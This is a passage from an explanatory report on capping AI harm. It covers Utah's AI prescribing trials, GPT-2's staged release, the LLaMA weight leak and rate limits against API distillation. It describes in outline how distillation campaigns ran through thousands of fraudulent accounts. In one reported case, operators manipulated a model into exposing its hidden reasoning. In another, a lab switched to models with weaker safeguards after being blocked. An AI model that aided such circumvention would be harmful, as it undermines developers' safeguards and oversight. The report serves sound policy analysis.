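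Stopping also works well, because a patient whose skin reacts badly can stop using the cream. The weak point is the delay in noticing a problem. If Nolla takes on 70 patients a week during the second stage, a new fault could affect all 70 before a physician reviews the first of them. The same kind of delay cost Knight Capital heavily, but here the harm grows slowly and most of it heals.

### Rare reactions and looser review

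A few hundred patients are too small a sample to reveal rare harms, since a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear among 500. This matters less for the drugs themselves, because doctors have prescribed these creams for decades and know their side effects. The trial mainly needs to test whether the AI chooses well among the creams.

The AI's own rare mistakes are a bigger worry, because there is no such experience with them. KSL quotes Fadul as saying Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. This should have exposed most common errors, but a pre-launch test doesn't include real patients who take poor photographs or leave things out.

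Some critics object that supervision weakens just as the number of patients grows. At the invented error rate of 4%, the AI would give wrong prescriptions to 200 of the 5,000 patients in the last stage. Physicians auditing 10% of the files would see about 20 of these. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but the other 180 patients would not benefit unless the audit led to a change. A sample can easily miss a single terrible decision even when it measures the average well, so sampling is suitable only where the worst decision is tolerable. That is probably the case for a few acne creams, but sampling is harder to defend for blood thinners.

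Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure of success, because the physician may be wrong too. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, co-written by the company's chief executive, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Their main diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the AI's diagnosis in 36.1% of them. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning but a rough measure of error. A pass mark of 95% could let through an AI that is seriously wrong one time in 20.

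In November 2026, the office posted a draft law on clinical AI for Utah's 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before the patient receives it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Neither the weekly reviews nor the monthly samples in Nolla's later stages would meet that definition.

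A physician's name appears on every prescription in these trials, and the state presents this as a source of accountability. But under the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of an AI renewal if the physician does not deal directly with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the agreement gives the named physician less reason to worry about renewals that nobody reviews.

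### The same AI as an open-ended assistant

Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot. By the time the company made its proposal to Utah, the chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats and was serving tens of thousands of people a day. The proposal describes the renewal service as a good fit with what the chatbot can already do, so the two probably share much of their technology. However, the agreement with Utah does not apply to the chatbot.

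The chatbot has no list of permitted actions from which to work out H. A pharmacist, the dose and a 90-day limit all constrain the harm from renewing the wrong drug. But if the chatbot tells someone with chest pain to lie down and rest, that person may die, and no software can check the advice against a list. A user might also ask on behalf of a parent, or post the answer on a forum where thousands of people read it, and the company can't take back an answer once someone has read it. The chatbot is anonymous by default, so the company could not reliably measure how much one person uses it.

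A cap of 500 users would still lower the expected harm, but it would not set a maximum, because nobody can put a number on H. This is true even of an assistant limited to medicine, and a general-purpose model can also answer questions about software, chemistry or anything else.

A company could, however, use a general-purpose model with Nolla's list without increasing the maximum harm from prescriptions, provided the surrounding software sends only approved prescriptions to the pharmacy, whatever else the model generates. But the restriction must cover everything the product does. If patients could also chat with the model, one of them might receive a reply that a cancerous mole was harmless, which the list of creams wouldn't prevent.

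The list also excludes most of what makes such a model useful, so companies will want to lengthen it. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza, and Nolla is exploring birth control. Each addition could help many people, but the state would have to work out the worst case again, even if the number of patients stayed the same.

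## The delayed release of GPT-2 and the leak of LLaMA

Every prescription in Nolla's trial goes through the company's own software, so Utah can count the patients and end the trial. But a language model can leave its developer's computers. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. OpenAI in 2019 and Meta in 2023 both tried to limit who had such a file. OpenAI's limit on its largest model lasted about six months, and Meta's about a week.

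### GPT-2's four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model predicts the next word of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it could write a page or more that made sense. It often needed a few tries, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version.

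The larger versions followed over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the process, gives the sizes in parameters, or weights. The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found each version's writing.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
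| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | none given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI wrote in February that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and it never claimed that the delay would stop others from doing so. It hoped to limit how many reproduced them at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

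OpenAI also meant to learn from each step by watching what people did with one version before deciding on the next. This works if each version is only a little more capable than the last, and the Cornell scores suggest that the final step was small. Credibility rose by 0.65 points between the May and August versions but by only 0.19 between August and November, although the model doubled in size. OpenAI gave this small increase as a reason to go ahead. The same reasoning would fail for an ability that appears only in the largest model.

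Four outside groups studied the larger versions before OpenAI released them publicly. Cornell studied whether machine-written disinformation fools people, and the University of Oregon studied bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested how well software can detect the model's writing after the model is trained further, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. OpenAI gave partners a copy of the model under contract, a secure interface to it, or both. The contract barred them from sharing the model and required them to report every four weeks. They also had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher.

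People in the Cornell surveys often noticed mistakes in the model's stories but explained them away. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies, as anyone with the weights could. They found that it picked up each ideology fairly quickly and wrote consistent propaganda for it.

OpenAI's best detector recognised GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a million posts on a website, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing would flag 9,500 of the machine's posts and 49,500 written by people. About five out of six flags would be wrong. Once a model's weights are public, detection is one of the few ways left to estimate how much people use it, and OpenAI's detector was too inaccurate for that.

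OpenAI also monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people who understood little about the technology, and this had died down by mid-May. A few people had explicit plans, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had written code to carry them out. These findings are reassuring about amateurs but provide little evidence about governments and organised criminals, who don't plan on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge.

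### Two students and $50,000 of computing

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published one, putting the weights online for anyone to download. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another lab, and collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had. Google provided the cloud computing for the training, worth about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets.

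OpenAI released its own full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then, an equivalent had been publicly available for more than two months.

The students argued that a delay protects people only if a model is hard to rebuild, and they had shown that GPT-2 wasn't. They also thought that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing would help defenders. They had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions. OpenAI, meanwhile, complained that it mostly couldn't find out how other people's attempts to rebuild GPT-2 were going.

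Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His restraint made no difference, because one other group's decision to publish was enough to make a replication public. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, since motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

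A rival can't avoid a fintech cap by copying a capped product. A rival that copies an Australian sandbox firm's product needs its own licence or exemption, and its customers' money counts toward its own limit. OpenAI could limit only its own copies of GPT-2, but the danger it feared came from an ability that others could build for $50,000.

### LLaMA's application form

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argues that few researchers had full access to large language models, which slowed work on problems such as bias and false statements. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case and only for noncommercial use.

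On 3 March, a copy of LLaMA appeared on the forum 4chan (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*). It was shared as a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other's computers, so there was no single copy for Meta to delete. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that Meta's vetting seemed to have been minimal (Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

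Stricter vetting would have helped, but it becomes less effective as the number of recipients grows. If each of n recipients has an independent chance p of leaking the file, then

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.5%, so 199 out of 200 recipients are trustworthy and careful. With four recipients, as many as OpenAI had partners, the chance of a leak is 2%. With 500, it is 92%. OpenAI's report mentions the same trade-off between the number of partners and the risk of a leak. Even keeping the weights in-house for a while may not prevent a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as an online service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

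Approving 500 people to hold a model's weights does not limit how many people end up using it. After one leak, the model could have 500 users or 5 million, and Meta would have no way to tell which.

Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak. In July, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Llama 2 among the models whose weights anyone can download.

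Stanford researchers soon showed how cheaply others could build on the weights. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) took the smallest LLaMA model and trained it further on 52,000 examples of instructions and good responses. In early tests, the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's commercial models. The project cost less than $600. According to Futurism, less than $500 of that went to OpenAI for use of its API, through which customers query models on the company's servers. The researchers were thus using answers from OpenAI's model to train Meta's model to imitate it. The $50,000 spent rebuilding GPT-2 paid for training from scratch, whereas Alpaca started from a model Meta had already trained.

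Stanford later took its public demo of Alpaca offline, partly because of hosting costs and partly over safety concerns, including the model's tendency to produce misinformation. Closing the demo did not affect copies elsewhere. In late March, Eric Wang had published a spinoff called Alpaca-LoRA, which could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer about the size of a credit card, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

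### A copy has no counter

Two of the four conditions for a ceiling fail as soon as the weights are out. The first is that every use counts against the right person. A model on somebody's own computer has no account attached to it and sends no record to its developer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model also has no usage limits, and that others can monitor it only poorly or not at all. Meta's licence still forbade commercial use, but a licence, like the law against structuring, can be used to punish people once they are identified and can't stop them at the time.

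The other is that somebody can stop the use before it does more harm. In the formula from the Knight Capital case, the maximum loss is C + r × t, where t is the time it takes to stop. For a model that nobody can recall, t has no upper limit, so a low C doesn't cap the loss. If Meta had discovered a dangerous ability in LLaMA in April 2023, it could only have asked people to delete their copies.

Hardware costs restrict use to some extent. *Beyond Release* estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers and electricity. Most people's home computers can't run it. But people can rent the chips by the hour, and smaller models that imitate larger ones can run on an ordinary PC. Hardware costs probably lower the expected harm, but nobody can set them the way a regulator sets a cap.

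A public model is not necessarily dangerous. GPT-2 has been free to copy since 2019, and unlimited use of it seems tolerable because a single use can do so little harm. Similarly, the number of patients using the acne creams in Utah matters less if the worst reaction is mild. Losing control over a copy matters most when the model's worst use is very harmful, and we can learn little about that case from GPT-2's history.

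### Keeping the weights and renting out the model

The obvious remedy is for the developer to keep the model's file and sell access to the model. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) makes the fullest argument for this. A model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool that does useful work. A developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes without giving them the information. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, by offering it to approved users through an API.

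Shevlane thinks that releasing part of the information doesn't work, because any amount that is enough for good uses is also enough for bad ones. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive outputs. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute had full use of it. Shevlane also warns that if a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of a model and then publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to learn it, much as the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 to write propaganda. Information also spreads easily and can't be taken back. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, shut out those who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

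So structured access lets the developer count and stop uses of the model again, at least when they go through its servers. It needs controls on who may do what with the model, and further controls to prevent people from modifying or rebuilding it to escape those limits. The second kind includes protecting the weights from theft, which is a heavier burden than protecting a card limit because a bank can restore a limit after a break-in, but a developer can't get stolen weights back.

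Part of the case for openness is that people can use open models for things no company would bother to offer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone without a signal. Mozilla advocates for open software, but these advantages are real. *Beyond Release* adds that people who run a model themselves keep their data private and can keep using the same version for as long as they like. That matters to a hospital that depends on a model, because a company able to withdraw the model from criminals could also withdraw it from the hospital.

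Others object that structured access gives too much power to a few companies. Shevlane replies that governments could regulate decisions about access, or other bodies could make them instead of the companies. Developers could also let outside researchers test a model without handing it over. This would answer some of Meta's original argument for sharing LLaMA, though researchers who depend on a company's permission are less free to criticise it.

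Both sides agree more than they seem to about small models, where openness has large benefits and the worst uses are mild. They disagree mainly about the most capable models. If a developer mistakenly keeps the weights of such a model private, that prevents some useful research, but the developer can still release them a month later. Publishing the weights can't be reversed, which seems a good reason to be slower to do it.

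### How long a restriction lasts now

Keeping weights private still doesn't prevent other companies from building and releasing an equally capable model. Raschka (2026) measured how long this takes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each important open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), he counted the days between its release and that of the first closed model on public sale to reach the same score on a combined index of tests.

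Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has the shortest gap of the models he lists. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026, the model matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its December release. Earlier gaps were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for the previous Kimi, so there is no clear trend.

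By 3 December, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind. That figure is 64 days plus the 29 days since the weights came out, during which no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi. The 64-day figure is a better measure of how long a restriction lasts, because after that anyone could download an equally capable model.

Other methods give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag may better reflect general ability.

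A model's hacking skills are a better guide to its dangerous uses than its general scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) found that the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores closed models had reached 6–7 months earlier. The analysis came out in October, about two months after GLM-5.3, so the gap at release may have been nearer four or five months. This roughly fits Anthropic's experience. In April, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of the model's hacking abilities. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that similarly capable models had now arrived. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of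 open ones, but Epoch AI's estimate points the same way.

All these intervals start when a developer announces a closed model or begins selling it. The developer may have had a model with the same abilities internally for some time before that, so the public gets less warning than the developer does.

### What a delay is worth

Delaying a model's release can prevent much more harm if defenders use the time to prepare. As an invented example, suppose that a model will cause $10 million of harm a month once it is public, and that we count the harm over the next three years. Releasing it immediately leads to $360 million of harm. Waiting four months without preparing reduces this to $320 million. If defenders spend those months fixing weaknesses and halve the monthly harm, the total falls to $160 million. Most of that reduction comes from the preparation, which keeps limiting harm after the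 release.

OpenAI's nine-month delay produced a public detector, studies of how people respond to machine-written text and a contract template that other labs could reuse. It also gave OpenAI the option to withhold the largest version if the smaller ones caused trouble. That option lost most of its value in August, when the students published their own version.

The $160 million is still an estimate of likely harm. If the model could do $1 billion of damage in a single use, the four-month delay would postpone that damage and might give somebody time to prevent it, but would not make it smaller.

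## Query limits and the copying of models through their APIs

A developer that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can count every query and close any account. OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how quickly each customer may send queries. However, customers keep the answers they receive, and a competitor with enough answers can train its own model on them. Anthropic says one Chinese company sent more than 150 million queries for this purpose, through thousands of accounts, in three months of 2026.

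### How a rate limit works

Many rate limits use a method called the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to b permits. Every query uses one permit, and the system adds r new ones a minute until the bucket is full. When the bucket is empty, the system rejects queries. Engineers call the permits tokens, but a token is also the unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.

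An account that starts with a full bucket can send at most

b + rT

queries in T minutes. With b = 60 and r = 60, this comes to 3,660 in the first hour. The bound is as firm as the one on investments in the Australian sandbox, since it doesn't depend on how the customer behaves. But if one person controls k accounts, it becomes

k(b + rT)

which has no maximum unless something limits k.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits* list the current limits for ordinary API customers. Each company has three main paid tiers, with a rate limit and a monthly spending cap.

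| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Requests a minute to the top widely available model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 4,000 |
| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 |

At 4,000 requests a minute, a customer could in theory send 5.76 million a day, but other limits take effect much sooner. Anthropic's lowest tier also allows only 100,000 tokens of output a minute from that model, or 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If an answer costs 5 cents (an invented price), the $500 monthly spending cap allows 10,000 answers. This cap resembles Australia's A$5 million limit more closely than the rate limits do, but it resets on the first of each month. Anthropic's largest customers negotiate their own limits and have no monthly cap.

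OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage server load. Its example of abuse is somebody flooding the API with requests to disrupt the service. Anthropic also cites misuse, capacity and fairness, and adds that the limits protect customers from spending more than they intended. Rate limits probably serve these purposes well, but none of these purposes requires limiting how much a customer can learn from the answers.

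OpenAI also sets its limits for organisations and projects rather than for individual users. If a business builds an app on OpenAI's model, and the app has 10,000 users, all of them share the same limit. OpenAI advises such businesses to set their own limits for each user and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds them.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A lab that wants its model to write better software begins by collecting programming tasks. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get. After throwing out the bad answers, it trains the student on the rest. If xᵢ is a task and yᵢ is the teacher's answer to it, the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

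−log q(y₁ | x₁) − log q(y₂ | x₂) − … − log q(yₙ | xₙ)

where q(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the student would write the teacher's answer. As this sum falls, the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on many tasks that weren't in the collection.

A rival can also use the teacher model to score the student model's attempts at a task, then train the student to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In this form of reinforcement learning, even short answers from the teacher, such as scores out of ten, can be valuable.

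Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Stanford's Alpaca showed that a basic imitation of a company's model can be made cheaply. The current dispute is about labs that distil other companies' models on a huge scale, through false accounts and against those companies' terms of service.

### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' queries with those of unrelated customers.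 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior senators on the US Senate's banking committee, about a larger campaign. Anthropic blamed operators linked to Qwen, the AI lab of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Euronext's *anthropic says alibaba illicitly extracted claude ai model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote that the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

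Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a figure five times as large. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

The two Alibaba totals almost certainly overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic doesn't say whether the later figure includes the earlier one, but both concern the same lab, and 36 of the 45 days the letter covers fall in May or June. If the letter's exchanges were spread evenly over those 45 days, about 23 million of them also belong to the later period, and the combined total is about 157 million rather than 180 million.

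On the same assumption, the other 128 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after 5 June. That is 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the period covered by the letter. Either the campaign's daily volume more than tripled after Anthropic identified it, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed. Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved the traffic to another group.

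In its September report, Anthropic also accuses six other Chinese companies. It attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. It says both companies passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training. According to the report, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

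OpenAI announced a case of its own on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators wanted the model's reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides because it would help others reproduce the model's abilities. They manipulated the model into writing out the reasoning where they could read it, without breaking into any database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw the first signs on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it found 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the operation, it had grown to 15,000 users.

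Dividing these totals by the number of accounts shows how little each account had to do.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs, February report | 16 million | 24,000 | not given | not known (670 in total) |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
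| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, customers' questions | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Suspicious prompts at OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

These averages cover the whole period, but many accounts were probably active for only part of it, because Anthropic kept banning them. If each of the 25,000 accounts in the June letter lasted only nine days, about 5,000 were active at any time and each sent about 130 queries a day, which is still a tiny fraction of what the published limits allow.

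### The evidence and the replies

On 8 September, three US agencies backed the accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies believe that these companies have distilled American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their model development rather than a supplement to it.

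The advisory is careless in places. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. Later updates to V3 may explain some of the confusion.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. The article also complains that the advisory offers no evidence. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at SenseTime and thought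 Anthropic was trying to stop competitors from advancing the way it had. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's questions about the June letter when that article was published.

The complaint about evidence is partly fair. Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for its claim that people working for Moonshot ran a "core cluster" of the July activity, and OpenAI was unsure whether all of the activity was related. Anthropic has given more detail. In February, it said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that details of other requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the outcome as a competitor and a supporter of controls on chip exports to China. The argument that distillation is normal doesn't rebut the charge of fraud, since a lab that distils its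 own model doesn't need false accounts.

How much the campaigns helped the Chinese labs is even less certain. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues for sanctions but accepts that outsiders can't easily measure the gain, and that it depends on the ability being copied and on the lab's skill in using the data. A White House memorandum from April took a more modest view than the September advisory. It found that the copies do not match the full abilities of American models but sell for less, as Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports. The think tank CNAS (2026) worries that the gains build up, because each generation of American models gives Chinese developers a new advance that they can keep.

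In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could produce significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help people acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. If that is right, a domain limit that blocks questions about viruses would not stop a rival from copying much of the general reasoning that makes a model useful for work on viruses.

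The number of exchanges matters more for judging query limits than who was behind them. Anthropic and OpenAI have the logs, so they are unlikely to be wrong about the rough volume. Whoever controlled the accounts got these answers while the companies' rate limits were in force.

### Why a tighter limit would mostly stop customers

One response is to lower the limit for each account. An operator who wants Q exchanges a day needs Q/q accounts if each may send q. For 3 million exchanges a day, a daily limit of 1,000 queries requires 3,000 accounts, fewer than Alibaba's operators allegedly used at their peak. A limit of 100 requires 30,000, only slightly more than the number in the June letter. A limit of 10 requires 300,000, which would be a real obstacle.

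Ordinary customers would reach these limits long before that. A programmer's AI agent sends a new request whenever it reads a file, changes some code or runs a test. At a hypothetical but ordinary pace of five requests a minute for six hours, it makes 1,800 in a day. A limit of 100 a day would stop it after 20 minutes. A shop's chatbot that sends six replies to each of 500 customers makes 3,000 requests. Both send more than the average account did at the peak of the Alibaba campaign.

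At OpenAI, the suspicious users averaged two prompts a day, so even a limit of one a day would only have halved their total number of prompts. No limit on individual accounts could have separated these users from everyone else. They stood out because thousands of them asked for the same kind of thing in the same way.

Moonshot's alleged practice of passing its own customers' questions to Claude makes the problem harder, because those questions were as varied as any ordinary users' questions. Each customer might use Moonshot's service only a few times a day, while Moonshot kept all the answers.

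### Checking who is behind an account

The weak point in k(b + rT) is k, the number of accounts, so it makes sense to limit k instead. Per-account limits do little to restrict someone who can open more accounts for almost nothing. OpenAI's lowest paid tier requires $5 in purchases, so 30,000 accounts would cost $150,000, all of which the operator could spend on queries. That is a small expense for a company training a leading AI model.

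Identity checks make false accounts harder to use. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, it can require the account's owner to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened the checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which resellers had exploited most. Checking everyone would catch more false accounts, but it would also deter honest customers and require Anthropic to store many people's identity documents.

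New organisations using Anthropic's API may start in an evaluation tier, with lower limits that rise as they build up a history. An operator who is copying a model and loses accounts every few days must keep replacing them with new ones, which have these lower limits. Honest customers also face the lower limits in their first weeks, but can use the API heavily later.

Even a perfect identity check would only show who opened the account. A reseller can pass on queries from hundreds of people, and a thief can use a real company's stolen credentials, so that the queries count against the company. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought exchanges, so it didn't need to send the queries itself. One of the four conditions for a ceiling is that use counts against the right person, and this condition often isn't met.

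A lab can spread its queries across several companies' models, so no single company can count them all. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top model on general sale, but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. American banks have the same difficulty with customers who split their cash between several banks. The joint advisory therefore recommends that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see.

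The advisory's other two immediate recommendations are to look for unusual behaviour and to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. None of the three recommendations is to lower query limits. A distiller may not notice altered answers, and so may not open new accounts. But a company that wrongly suspects an honest customer would give that customer worse answers without saying so, which seems hard to justify if the customer is a hospital or an engineering firm.

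### The case for query limits

Query limits still make copying slower and more expensive. If a distiller needs N exchanges and each account can send r a day, copying takes about

N / (k × r)

days. Take N as 10 million and r as 1,000. One account would need 27 years, while 1,000 accounts would need ten days and 25,000 would need about ten hours. The limit therefore stops a lone imitator almost completely and forces a company to build or hire a network. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a delay of several weeks could matter commercially, and it gives the developer time to notice.

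Query limits also make distillers easier to detect, because a distiller then has to coordinate thousands of accounts instead of sending everything from one that looks like a large business. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent matching patterns of traffic at the same times. A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of slight variations on it from hundreds of accounts are strong evidence of a campaign.

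More accounts also mean more chances of a mistake. If each account has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing its link to the operator, a network of 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of revealing at least one link. That gives investigators a lead, although it need not expose the whole network.

The limits also give investigators a standard for comparison. The joint advisory suggests looking for subscriptions with far more use than normal, and for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, which few ordinary customers do.

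A query limit supported by good detection is worth having because it lowers the expected amount of copying. It can't set a ceiling on copying, though, because nobody knows how many queries are safe to allow. Alpaca used 52,000 examples. Lawfare mentions a case reported by Google in which the operator sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Alibaba's alleged total is 1,500 times that number. The number a lab needs depends on what it wants to copy and how good its own model already is, and better training methods will probably reduce it.

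The total harm can also exceed the sum of the harms from separate exchanges. One worked answer about a programming bug harms nobody, but millions of them can help produce a new model that answers unlimited queries for anyone. Anthropic warns that its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to such a model. If the new model's developer publishes the weights, nobody can count how often people use it.

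Closing the accounts doesn't undo the copying. OpenAI took almost four weeks from the first activity it saw to stop the July campaign, and the operators could keep whatever they had already collected. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but Anthropic could not delete the answers MiniMax had saved. Just Security argues for export restrictions and sanctions partly for this reason. Companies can ban accounts, but replacements appear within hours, and the labs doing the copying lose little by trying again. Sanctions might deter the next campaign but, like the criminal law on structuring, they come too late to limit the one that prompted them.

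### When a query budget gives a provable bound

A limit on queries to personal records can provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask how many of its patients have a certain disease. If the answer rises from 412 to 413 in a day, and only one new patient arrived in that time, the researchers have learned that patient's diagnosis.

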